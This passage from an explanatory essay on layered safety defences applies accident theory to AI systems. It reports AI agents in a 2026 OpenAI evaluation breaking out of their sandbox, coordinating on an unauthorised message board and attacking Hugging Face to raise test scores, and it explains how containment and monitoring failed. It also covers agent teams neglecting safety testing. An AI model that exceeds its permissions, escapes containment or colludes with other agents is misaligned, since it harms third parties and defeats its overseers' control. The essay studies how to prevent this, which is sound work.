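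Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated adding guards to a simple security system, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. A simulation can show that a mechanism follows from certain assumptions about guards, but not that real guards behave that way. Bunn, in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, suggested further ways a larger force could backfire, including by damaging guards' sense of being valued members of a team. Interviews with guards gave some evidence of such effects at US plants. But Bunn argued that these arguments, including his own, show only that the size of a guard force needs careful thought, and that more guards might still bring a substantial benefit.

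Whether an extra layer helps depends on how much it weakens the others. Suppose the shop has two independent layers that each miss 5% of fraud, so one fraud in 400 gets through. Adding a third that misses 20% cuts this to one in 2,000 if the first two stay as good. But if their miss rates rise to 12% because people count on the third, about one in 350 gets through, which is worse than with two layers. The break-even miss rate is about 11%. If the third layer missed only 5%, the first two would each have to miss more than 22% before the shop was worse off. A weak extra layer is therefore the most likely to make the shop less safe.

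AI agents can also do less when they work in a group. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked Claude models to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. The data made it impossible to meet both targets, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. In some runs one agent did all the work, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents.

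The team's program caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agent's did. The gap was about 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, 35 for Claude Opus 4.6 and one for Claude Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models tested, at three points. A developer therefore could not have predicted the team's behaviour from tests of one agent, or from a team's results on another task.

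Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data or to try to fix a danger they found. Once the researchers accounted for testing, discovery and attempted fixes, 84% of the average gap disappeared. The news task supports this explanation less clearly, since the same behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap with only one model. The Claude model that searched the transcripts for these behaviours also already had information about how each run had ended. It had to quote evidence for each finding, but this information might still have influenced its findings.

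The coders had different jobs, so they were not redundant guards of the kind Sagan discussed. The reviewers that the researchers added were closer to an extra layer. The researchers tried three arrangements: giving each coder its own reviewer, having the coders review one another, and having the manager review everything. They then tried all three with instructions to look for safety problems in the whole system. None reliably closed the gap. This suggests that a checker adds little if nobody is responsible for the final result, though it doesn't show that reviewers made the teams less safe.

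Giving one coder that responsibility worked better. With a safety lead who could change any file, the share of cases caught was 26 percentage points higher than with the ordinary team, on average across the models. When the manager also wrote down the safety requirements for everyone, the gain was 32 points. This is stronger evidence for diffusion of responsibility than the transcripts, because the researchers changed who was responsible and saw the results improve. But they tested only Claude models, so other companies' agents might respond differently.

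### Perrow's normal accidents

Two other theories compete with both accounts. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have disasters however well people run them. These systems are interactively complex, so faults in different parts can combine in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so one event leads to the next too quickly for anyone to step in.

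Perrow's standard example is Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant where a relief valve stuck open in 1979. The instruments gave partly contradictory readings, and operators acted on a mistaken view of what was happening in the reactor. Their training had covered expected faults, but not this combination. Barkett and colleagues add that years of informal workarounds had widened the gap between written procedure and practice. The two explanations are compatible, but Perrow's better explains the confusion in the control room, which could have overwhelmed even a crew that had followed every procedure.

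Perrow also gives a reason to distrust extra layers even when nobody is careless. Each new safeguard is another part that can interact with the rest. Boeing added MCAS to make the aircraft handle more safely, for example, but a false reading caused it to endanger the aircraft. Sagan contrasts Perrow's theory with the usual belief that redundancy makes systems more reliable.

His theory explains the last minutes of the Lion Air flight well. The pilots faced a confusing mixture of alerts while the software repeatedly undid their corrections. It is less convincing about the design, because a Boeing employee had asked about a single-sensor failure in an email almost three years earlier, so the interaction was foreseeable.

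The main weakness of Perrow's theory is that it does not predict when an accident will happen. A complex plant that runs safely for 40 years does not refute it, because an accident may still happen. The theory is more useful for choosing between designs. For example, the shop could loosen the coupling by holding each refund for an hour instead of letting the agent pay it at once, which would give staff time to stop a bad batch.

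### Leveson's theory of control

Nancy Leveson, who ran the experiment with John Knight on independent programs, treats safety as a problem of control. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) she argues that accidents happen when a system fails to enforce a limit on its behaviour, such as "never push the nose down when the aircraft is already descending too steeply". A controller, whether a person or a program, acts on a model of the thing it controls and needs feedback to keep that model accurate. If the model is wrong, the controller can cause an accident even when every component works.

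MCAS fits this description closely. The sensor was faulty, but the software responded to its reading as designed. In 2012 Boeing considered a warning that would tell pilots when MCAS failed to activate, but it never installed one as a separate indicator, and the pilots had no display showing when MCAS was acting. The same analysis also applies to the regulator. The FAA was supposed to control Boeing's design, but its officials approved a change to the manual based on an out-of-date description of MCAS. An investigator can use this one method to trace bad feedback from the cockpit to the regulator, but cannot do so with Reason's slices or Vaughan's precedents.

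Barrett and colleagues recommend that reviewers of AI safety cases ask for a diagram of this kind. Their own diagram for Google DeepMind had eleven parts, including the people who set tasks, the software that gives the model tools, the safety monitors and the staff who respond to incidents. The company's tests covered only one part, the model. A list of layers might also have included the monitors and the staff, but it would not have shown who receives which information or who can stop what.

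Leveson accepts that organisations tend to move towards higher risk, but Vaughan's account explains in more detail why people let a control decay and how they can look at the evidence and still approve each step. Leveson's method also does not put a probability on each missing control, so an assessor with a long list of them still has to decide which to fix first.

An analysis of control might begin with a rule that the shop's payment tool did not enforce: no refund for a returned coat until the warehouse has received it. Enforcing that rule would have prevented the £40,000 loss whatever the email filter missed. Vaughan's account better explains the raised approval limit and the muted alert, since both safeguards had worked until people found reasons to do without them.

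## A case from 2026: OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its most capable models could break into software. AI agents running on two of those models left the isolated environment meant to contain them and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Nobody had told them to do this, and they were looking for a way to score better on the test.

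Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August. The harm was small compared with Challenger or the 737 MAX, but the incident is a useful test of both accounts because OpenAI has disclosed a good deal about what its staff noticed in the two months beforehand.

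### What staff saw and what they decided

The dates below come from the technical report and from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary that appeared the same day.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI reports no action |
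| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents using a shared internal service as a message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the shared service | They opened a security incident, took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
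| 7 July | The service was running again, with the known weaknesses blocked | They resumed the tests |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | The monitoring tool raised another alert | They began stopping the tests and investigating |
| 20–21 July | Evidence from the two companies matched | OpenAI told Hugging Face, then the public |

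Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, writes that OpenAI saw models escaping in late May and let the evaluation run. This merges two events. OpenAI decided to continue the evaluation on 27 June, and it has not explained what happened after the earlier sighting.

The agents were back on the internet by 8 July, a day after the restart, and were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI noticed neither at the time. OpenAI (2026) first announced that its own security team had discovered the activity, which is only partly right. The alert on 19 July concerned separate activity against OpenAI's own systems, and Hugging Face had already disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Michael Dalton, an OpenAI security engineer, told a conference that staff had not realised the agents had broken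 out a second time until Hugging Face's disclosure.

### Which layers were missing

OpenAI had switched off many of the safeguards that protect its customers, including the classifiers that normally stop its models from doing dangerous cyber work. It disabled the classifiers so that the test would show the most the models could do. That is a good reason, since a refusal reveals little about whether a model can do a task. But it does not justify leaving out monitoring, because a monitor that only alerts staff would not have changed the scores. OpenAI already monitored the written reasoning of many models in training and of most of its internal coding agents, but it did not run those monitors on these tests.

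Containing the agents therefore depended mostly on the isolated environment. It was supposed to keep them away from the internet and each other, but both barriers relied on one internal service that supplied software packages, and many workloads used the same shared credential to reach it. When agents found ways to misuse that service, both barriers failed. OpenAI concluded that each security objective needs "multiple, overlapping, and independent security controls".

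The models' training was another weak layer. Wijk and colleagues found that agents realised the attack was out of bounds, but of the 533 agents active on the message board during its rapid growth, over 90% joined in. The agents' judgements were also not independent. One agent held back because the action was unauthorised, then went ahead when another agent posted a message telling it to go.

The test also contained what Reason called a latent condition. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and some of those may be impossible. OpenAI could have counted these unsolved tasks beforehand. They made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

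On 5 and 6 July, staff removed the shared credential from new workloads and blocked the weaknesses they had found. But the rebuilt service still linked the isolated environment to the outside, and the agents soon found another weakness in it. Hugging Face's security team, the only layer of defence that did not depend on OpenAI, eventually detected and contained the intrusion.

The test lacked the instructions and software that surround OpenAI's models in commercial use. OpenAI has since estimated that adding them could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during this test more than a hundredfold. It also estimates that its current reasoning monitor, another missing layer, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

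Both estimates need some caution. A hundredfold cut in 700 attackers would still leave seven, and agents on a shared message board can all use what one of them discovers. OpenAI also used what it learned from the investigation to make its monitoring techniques better at spotting this kind of behaviour, so the monitor may have performed better than it would have in July. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and a tool had already raised the alarm on 27 June.

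*The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) argues that known methods of controlling agents would have prevented the incident. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, calls it a "losing battle" to focus only on securing test environments, because agents with the same motives will be much more capable in six months (Axios, *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*). Both could be right, since better containment might have stopped these agents but might not stop more capable ones.

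### The case for erosion

The two months before the attack look something like the history of the O-rings. OpenAI's staff saw agents doing what the design forbade, traced the alert to its source, and decided that the test could continue. This differs from the clothing shop, where staff muted their alert. The Decoder quotes an OpenAI employee who told *TIME* that models had escaped before and that "we always try to patch them". If escapes were familiar and a patch was the usual response, another escape might not have seemed a reason to stop the test.

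More serious evidence appeared in late September. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a *New York Times* article republished by The Straits Times, reports that two employees emailed top executives months before the incident. They worried that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible to release the models on time, and the employees say no extra security measures followed. Marcus (2026) reproduces the article's opening paragraphs in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*.

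This resembles Vaughan's culture of production. It also suggests that the burden of proof had fallen on the people who wanted more caution, as it did on Thiokol's engineers.

### Normalisation, secrecy or an unfamiliar threat

Normalisation requires an earlier standard, and OpenAI had one for its agents, since it calls their internet access "disallowed". Its rules for staff seem to have been much vaguer. It had an incident response plan, but it set out to define which behaviour requires escalation and who can stop a test or approve a restart only after the attack. For the most severe alerts, staff should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI has not described any rule that its on-call staff set aside on 27 June comparable to the launch constraint that Mulloy needed to waive at NASA.

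The missing monitors do not fit the concept well either. OpenAI writes that its monitoring of models' reasoning had historically focused on internal coding, not research work. If so, the company failed to build a layer, which is different from letting one decay. Judging by the emails, executives knew about a gap and left it open. That may have been reckless, but it looks more like a decision about priorities than a gradual change in what seemed safe. The deadlines the executives mentioned applied to models due for release, while the model behind most of the attack was never meant for release.

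OpenAI also did not accept everything it saw, since it took the compromised service offline on 5 July. Only six weeks passed between the first sighting and the restart, whereas NASA's precedents built up over years. A company that launches thousands of agents at a time might set precedents faster than NASA did with a few shuttle launches a year, but OpenAI has disclosed only one decision to continue despite a warning.

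Structural secrecy explains the restart better. Responders knew about the message board on 27 June, but eight days later the leaders responsible for incident response did not know it existed or understand why communication between the agents mattered. Another team had seen activity on the board in May. At least two groups inside OpenAI therefore had information that the people directing the response lacked, as happened with O-ring erosion at NASA. But structural secrecy does not explain why the on-call staff, who had the information, thought the test could continue, or why executives did not act on emails they had received.

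Staff most likely made the decision on 27 June because they did not recognise the danger. A test of hacking ability is supposed to produce hacking, so signs of an attack inside the test network could have looked like the test working as intended. OpenAI says that the wider implications of the message board and the internet access were "not yet understood" when it resumed the tests. *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* adds that the company first understood the attack on Hugging Face "primarily as a security issue". A security team that finds a flaw in a program will fix it, but may not ask why the agents went looking for one.

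This explanation is convenient for OpenAI, and it has limits. If employees knew that models had escaped before, and two of them had warned executives about monitoring, the company was not completely unaware of the problem. The published evidence still favours the view that the test continued in June because the threat was unfamiliar, and resumed in July with so little changed because of structural secrecy. Given the emails, normalisation remains possible, but it would require OpenAI to have abandoned a stricter practice, and nobody has yet identified one.

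### Hindsight and the limits of the inquiry

OpenAI asks readers to allow for hindsight, as Vaughan did for NASA. It writes in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in its summary that they "should have". The allowance is fair for the attack on Hugging Face, which would have been hard to predict in May. It is less persuasive for 27 June, because responders had already found out that agents were using a shared service to communicate.

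The outside investigators cannot settle the question because it was not part of their assignment. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. The sighting in May, the alert in June and the incident on 5 July all came earlier. Wijk and colleagues also state that their scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation, its planned fixes and confirming the claims in its report.

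The outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but the researchers say they noted any redaction that was important to their conclusions. Their findings are the best outside evidence of what the agents did. But the inquiry shared a weakness with what it was investigating, because, according to Axios, the researchers relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the material, including one that had taken part in the hack. They do not believe it deceived them, but they cannot confirm this.

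### Anthropic's review of its own tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to start searching its own records on 23 July, and Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. By the next day it had found the first three of the four break-ins described earlier, in six of 141,006 runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates the earliest of the three to April. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that provided the test environment, had noticed that the environment was connected to the internet. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach had not detected the activity.

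Missing layers of defence can explain those three months, but normalisation cannot, because people cannot come to accept something they have not seen. Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet before the tests, monitoring the logs in real time or reviewing the records more thoroughly could have helped. It admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on "a single layer of defense", the configuration of the environment.

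Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts after the fact, which made six runs in 141,006 easy to miss. A random 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance of including at least one of them, and a 10% sample about a 47% chance.

Anthropic stresses that its models used a connection somebody had left open, whereas OpenAI's models broke out. It also notes that it found the incidents itself, although it started looking only after OpenAI's announcement. In July Anthropic considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but by the end of August it blamed both. OpenAI likewise first saw a security problem and later came to see misaligned behaviour behind it. The similarity of these first diagnoses gives some support to the view that the threat was hard to recognise, though an operational fault is also a less damaging diagnosis for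 a company that sells the models.

### Records that could decide the question

Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that OpenAI's report contains essentially none of the employees' reasoning. An investigator with access to internal documents would need that evidence, because the same decision can fit all three explanations until the reasons for it are known.

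| Record | Evidence of normalisation | Evidence of structural secrecy | Evidence of an unfamiliar threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages from the team that saw the activity in May | Colleagues replied that this was usual and harmless | The warning never left the team | Nobody thought the activity mattered outside that one task |
| Notes on the decision of 27 June | Staff cited earlier escapes that had done no damage | Staff wanted to tell leaders but had no clear way to do so | Staff thought the activity was part of the test |
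| Approval to resume on 7 July | Approvers knew about the message board and accepted it | Approvers had never heard of it | Approvers knew about it but considered only the software flaws |
| The employees' emails and the replies | OpenAI had relaxed an earlier monitoring requirement | The warning did not reach the people running the tests | Executives saw no way for a test to harm outsiders |

A complete list of alerts from OpenAI's tests over the previous year, with the response to each, would be more useful still. Looking only at the alerts that preceded the attack would be like looking only at the shuttle flights with O-ring damage. If staff once halted tests when agents reached the internet but gradually stopped doing so, that would be strong evidence of normalisation. If they had always let such tests run, no stricter practice had eroded. If the alert on 27 June was one of hundreds that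 month, nearly all harmless, the decision to continue would be easier to understand, and the number of alerts would itself be a weakness to fix.

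## Technical safeguards

The two barriers in OpenAI's test environment failed together because both relied on one internal service. A third barrier that relied on the same service would have helped little. The clothing shop has the same problem if its email filter and refund agent run on one model. The most direct remedy is a layer that does not depend on any model.

### A layer outside the model

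Bloomfield and Rushby advise developers to trust the learned part of a system as little as they can and to put a guard around it. A guard is a separate component that checks what the system is doing and intervenes if an action breaks a rule. This checking, which engineers call runtime verification, is easier than verifying the whole design because it covers only the situation that has arisen.

One of their examples is an AI-controlled unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays inside a certain block of airspace. An ordinary navigation system can detect when the aircraft is leaving that airspace, and an ordinary guidance system can turn it back. Both work regardless of why the AI went off course. The cap in the shop's payment tool works the same way.

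A guard also needs its own source of facts. The payment tool, for example, has to look up the price of an order itself. If it took the price from the agent's summary of an email, a fraudster who deceived the agent could get a false price past the tool too. *Model-Centered Assurance For Autonomous Systems* (Jha, Rushby and Shankar, 2020) describes the drawback of this independence. A self-driving car might swing wide to give a cyclist room, and a simple lane-keeping monitor without access to the car's plan might steer it back towards the cyclist. A monitor that uses the car's model of the road can check the plan several moments ahead, but any error in that model will also affect the monitor.

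Jha and colleagues prefer the shared picture for overall safety and use independent monitors for last-second protection and for checking that the car is in conditions it was designed for. The shop should lean towards independent monitors, because a wrongly blocked refund only annoys a customer and takes up a clerk's time, whereas a wrong swerve could kill someone.

Simple code cannot check everything, such as whether a photograph shows a torn coat. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest changing the task until a simple guard can do the job. A driverless shuttle bus needs AI to detect pedestrians if it shares the road with them, but not if it has its own track. Similarly, the shop can refuse to pay until the warehouse has scanned the returned coat.

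Learned checkers still have a use, though a smaller one. Bloomfield and Rushby see no feasible way to show that two learned components fail independently, so they borrow an arrangement from nuclear power. A plant's control system runs it efficiently, a limitation system keeps it within safe bounds, and a thoroughly verified shutdown system guarantees that it can stop safely. The safety claim rests on the shutdown system. The limitation system almost certainly reduces the number of emergency shutdowns, which are disruptive and expensive. The shop can likewise use an AI filter to reduce the number of bad requests that reach the payment tool, as long as the safety case does not multiply the two miss rates.

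Some evidence suggests that external rules work on AI agents. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) cites one rule-based system that prevented unsafe actions by coding agents in more than 90% of cases. It also cites another that followed its rules perfectly on retail and airline benchmarks, though perfect compliance does not show that the rules themselves were right.

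Bensalem and colleagues also argue that no single checkpoint is enough, because the facts it would need become available at different times. The shop can check whether its policy allows the refund when the email arrives. It can check whether the coat is back only after the warehouse scan, and whether payments are going out too fast only while it is making them. These checks do not back each other up, since each covers something the others do not, so their failure rates add instead of multiplying. If each of the three checks fails 1% of the time, the chance that any of them fails is at most 3%, however closely their failures are related. This bound is much weaker than the product rule's one in a million, but it does not require the failures to be independent.

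Guards can raise false alarms, step in too abruptly, or cover only a narrow range of situations. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests in which automatic emergency braking was somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but useless against sideways collisions at junctions. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) describes a general trade-off between broad coverage and strong enforcement, and warns that heavy layering can add delays and irritate users.

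False alarms also erode a guard, because each one is a reason to add an exception, and after enough exceptions nobody can verify the guard any more. Someone may add a language model to judge the unclear cases, which would bring back the weakness the guard was meant to avoid. The shop can slow this erosion by putting the payment tool in the charge of someone who is not also responsible for the speed of refunds. Bloomfield and Rushby note that critical industries already require technical and organisational independence between development and verification, in proportion to the danger.

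The payment tool also needs its own credentials, stored where the agent cannot reach them, instead of a shared credential like OpenAI's. Separate credentials mean more keys to renew and more outages when one expires. Staff under pressure may respond by issuing a single key with access to everything, so the shop should periodically check what each key can access.

### Testing each layer where it runs

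A layer may be broken for months before anyone notices, as the isolation around Anthropic's security tests was. Regular tests limit how long this can last, and a short formula shows by how much. Suppose a layer breaks unnoticed at an average rate λ, and someone tests it at intervals of T and repairs any fault at once. The chance that it breaks during an interval is about λT. The break is equally likely to come at any moment, so on average the layer is then down for half the interval. Overall, the share of time for which it is down is about:

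λT / 2

*Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, applies this formula to industrial safety equipment. If the shop's email filter breaks silently once every four years, its failure rate λ is 0.25 a year. The filter would then be down about 12% of the time with yearly tests and about 1% with monthly tests.

| Test interval | Share of time the filter is down | Frauds per year that meet a broken filter, at 20 frauds a day |
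|---|---|---|
| One year | 12% | About 900 |
| One month | 1% | About 76 |
| One week | 0.2% | About 18 |
| One day | 0.03% | 2 or 3 |

HSE restricts the formula to equipment that is needed no more than once a year and no more than twice as often as it is tested. A relief valve may meet those conditions, but the shop's filter does not. The formula still gives the average share of time the filter is down, which is one of the two interpretations that Lundteigen and Rausand offer in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*. But at 20 frauds a day, the next one is about an hour away, so the shop can't expect to find the fault first. It should choose the test interval based on how many frauds it can tolerate getting past the filter.

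Unlike a valve, which wears out, software usually fails because someone has changed something, such as a password, a file format or the supplier's model. The shop should therefore test after every change as well as on a schedule.

The tests have to cover the whole layer in its real setting. Staff can test the filter by sending a simulated fraudulent email through the live mailbox. They can test the isolated environment by trying to reach an outside website from inside it and confirming that the attempt fails. They can test the fraud alert by triggering it and timing how long a person takes to respond, a test that a muted alert would fail even if its software worked.

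Testing all the layers on the same day is convenient, but it makes them more likely to be broken at the same time, because each layer is most likely to be broken just before its test. If two layers each break silently once in four years on average and are tested yearly, both are broken about 1.7% of the time when the tests fall on the same day. Testing them six months apart reduces this to about 1.1% for the same amount of work.

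The formula assumes that a test finds every fault. *Pfd formulae considering imperfect proof tests* (Gabriel, Menck and Hildebrandt, 2016) calls this overly optimistic for many applications, and HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* reports that periodic tests sometimes miss hidden faults. Suppose the shop's monthly test can find 90% of the filter's possible faults, and only a thorough yearly examination finds the rest. The filter is then down about 2.2% of the time instead of 1%, and the faults that the monthly test misses cause more than half of that downtime.

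Gabriel and colleagues point out that in industrial plants, creating a dangerous condition to test a safeguard is often infeasible or itself dangerous. The shop can test more safely, because a fake fraud that gets through can pay a card the shop owns. Its tests are more likely to fail because they become familiar. If staff send the same ten emails every month, the filter's supplier may tune the filter to catch those ten while it gets worse at catching others, so the shop needs to keep writing new ones. It should also occasionally switch off a copy of the filter and confirm that the test reports a failure, because a broken test can otherwise be mistaken for a working filter.

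### Exceptions that end by themselves

Tests check a layer against its current settings, so they cannot show that someone has loosened those settings. After the shop raised its approval limit to £500, a test would have passed because clerks saw every refund above £500. The shop has to record its exceptions and make them expire to catch this sort of change.

An override log should record who bypassed which safeguard, for how long, why, and what happened next. A waiver should have an end date that the software enforces. If the payment tool's limit is raised from £200 to £500 until 2 January, it returns to £200 that morning unless whoever wants the higher limit makes a case for keeping it. By contrast, the 1983 waiver that let the shuttle fly without a working back-up seal was still in force when Challenger was launched.

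Expiry dates on waivers only help if managers sometimes refuse to renew. Suppose the shop grants one new month-long waiver every month. If managers renew a third of expiring waivers, an average of 1.5 are open at any time. If they renew 95%, the average is 20, and the end dates have become a formality, as NASA's launch constraint did. The renewal rate is therefore worth tracking, and each renewal should require evidence that was not available the first time.

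Staff have to write down the reasons for each waiver, which takes time. A waiver that lapses without warning can also block honest customers, so the software should remind the waiver's owner a week ahead. If asking for a waiver is too slow, people will find a way round the safeguard that leaves no record. An empty log could therefore mean either that nobody bypasses the safeguard or that nobody records doing so. The case for expiring waivers comes mainly from accident histories like Challenger's, which show how open-ended exceptions persist but not how many accidents an end date would prevent.

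The log also makes it possible to set alarms on trends. These alarms should compare each month's bypasses with a fixed baseline from the original safety case. If bypasses rise by 5% a month, an alarm set to go off at 20% above the previous month will never sound, even though bypasses will be about 80% higher after a year.

False alarm rates should be tracked separately over time, because false alarms are often why people mute an alert. Suppose the shop's fraud alert catches 19 of the 20 frauds among 4,000 daily requests but also flags 2% of the honest ones. Staff receive about 99 alerts a day, of which 80 are false. If the false-alarm rate rises to 5%, they receive about 218, and fewer than one in ten is real. A test of the filter alone would show nothing wrong, because the alert still catches as much fraud as before, but staff now have a strong reason to ignore it. The shop should treat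 the rise as a fault in the alert and fix it before anyone mutes the alert.

### Giving a safety case limits

A safety case can become false even if none of its documents change. According to *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025), engineers often separate assurance during development from assurance in operation, which leaves a fragmented argument that cannot adapt to updates. DNV, which sells assurance services, also describes in *AssuranceOps* how safety cases become outdated when teams update them manually and only occasionally.

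In their Assurance 2.0 method, Bloomfield and Rushby ask for an "indefeasible" argument, meaning one that no credible new information would overturn. They want reviewers to look for reasons why each claim might be false. If a system's supplier can replace the model, an argument can meet that standard only under stated conditions. The shop's case might hold for one version of the model, refunds of up to £500, emails in English, and clerks who handle no more than 100 approvals a day. If one of those conditions changes, the claims that depend on it lapse.

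Some conditions, such as the version of the model, are easy to check, but others need measurement. For these, UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles and other autonomous products, requires safety performance indicators. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) defines an indicator as a measurement with a threshold, tied to a claim in the safety case. Nobody can judge whether a camera that misses 1% of pedestrians is good enough until someone states what the rest of the car needs from it. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false, and someone has to revise the argument as well as repair the system.

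For the shop, a few indicators might look like this.

| Claim | Indicator | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Clerks catch wrong refunds above £200 | Share of planted wrong refunds that clerks approve | 10% |
| Little fraud reaches the payment tool | Refunds the tool blocks per 1,000 requests | 1 |
| Staff respond to fraud alerts | Time from a test alert to a person's reply | 15 minutes |
| The model that answers is the one the shop tested | Requests answered by another version | None |

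All of these can give warning before the shop loses money. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) explains that UL 4600 calls for leading indicators, such as unexpected activations of a fail-safe, as well as indicators that count past harm. A refund blocked by the payment tool is a leading indicator because it shows that an earlier safeguard has failed before any money has been lost.

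An indicator that crosses its threshold shows that a claim is false, but the claim may still be false if no threshold is crossed. Ratiu and colleagues therefore propose monitoring the indicators themselves. If a loss occurs without warning from any indicator, the set is incomplete. They describe this work as initial. A requirement in a standard is better evidence that engineers agree on a method than that the method prevents accidents.

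An indicator erodes most easily when someone loosens its threshold after a breach, as NASA did with O-ring damage. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out that UL 4600 lets the creator of a safety case define "safe", so it may not prevent this. An organisation can treat a looser threshold as a waiver that needs a reason and an end date.

### Audits that expire

Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, tested how long an audit of a rented model stays accurate. The audit measured bias rather than safety, but the same difficulty applies to both, because the provider could change the model without involving the auditor. Language models read pitches from start-ups and decided whether to invest and how much, while Facchini varied the founder's name and university. Facchini ran the test on three dates over 13 months, with 248,400 requests in all.

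Only one of the four models in the first audit was still available in the same way a year later. The providers had retired two, and a third was no longer offered on the service Facchini had used to access it. The remaining model had the same name, but its overall pattern of biases had changed by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.005). Its preference for founders from elite universities had fallen from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations. However, no single bias had changed enough to pass the study's strictest test, and the first audit had not recorded which model answered each request. The result is good evidence that the old figures were out of date, but it does not show why.

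Every model favoured elite universities in every run, so a general warning about that bias would have stayed true. But a narrow measurement could have misled people badly. Among founders who received money, the newer DeepSeek model gave elite graduates about €9,400 more than the others, compared with €30,400 for the older model. An auditor tracking only that figure would have reported an improvement, even though the gap between the shares of each group that received any money had grown from 7 to 33 percentage points.

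Providers' notice periods offer limited protection. Facchini found that they ranged from no stated minimum to six months, and that none of the contracts guaranteed a stable model. In the two cases where Facchini could compare policy with practice, OpenAI and Mistral had each given three months' notice instead of six. In October 2026 Google began sending requests for one Gemini model to its successor. It announced this in a changelog, but customers who kept using the old name would have seen no warning in the model's replies.

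Facchini advises customers to use a fixed version where they can, log which version answers each request, and repeat the audit when a provider announces a change. They should also rerun a standard set of tests on a schedule, because a version's name does not guarantee its behaviour. One Claude model's preference for elite graduates rose from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations in five weeks under an unchanged name. Facchini repeated the test only once for each model, so the rise might be ordinary variation between runs.

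Repeating everything after each change would take a lot of work. DNV recommends reassessing when the system changes, a problem appears or new evidence arrives, and limiting the work to the parts affected. With a new model, the shop would have to repeat its tests of the agent, the filter and the clerks, but it could keep the evidence for the payment tool's code. Even this limited work is substantial. To have an 80% chance of noticing that the filter's miss rate has risen from 10% to 15%, the shop would need about 700 fraudulent test emails for each version. Running them takes minutes, but writing 700 realistic frauds takes much longer. The shop will be tempted to call the next update minor and skip the tests, so the change itself should trigger them, however small someone thinks it is.

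Bloomfield and Rushby describe a way to approve simple components in stages. If engineers already have strong reasons to believe a component has no faults, a period of failure-free testing can support confidence in a period of use about ten times as long. The first approval can cover only that period, and experience during it can support the next approval. The payment tool could qualify, but they warn that learned components may not.

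An expired case also needs a consequence short of switching everything off, or people will be reluctant to admit that it has expired. Ratiu and colleagues list graded responses for self-driving cars, from lower speeds to a smaller operating area to grounding the whole fleet. The shop could lower the refund cap, then let the agent only draft refunds for clerks to pay, and stop the agent only if that is not enough. If the shop writes these steps down in advance and builds them into the payment tool, the tool can withdraw the agent's authority to pay on the day the supplier changes the model, without anyone having to argue for it first.

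## Organisational safeguards

Technical safeguards last only if the organisation controls who may change them and listens to the people who object. If the clothing shop's manager tells an engineer to remove the cap from the payment tool, the cap could be gone the same day. NASA reorganised its safety work with this in mind after the Challenger accident, but it lost another shuttle, Columbia, 17 years later.

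### What NASA reformed after Challenger

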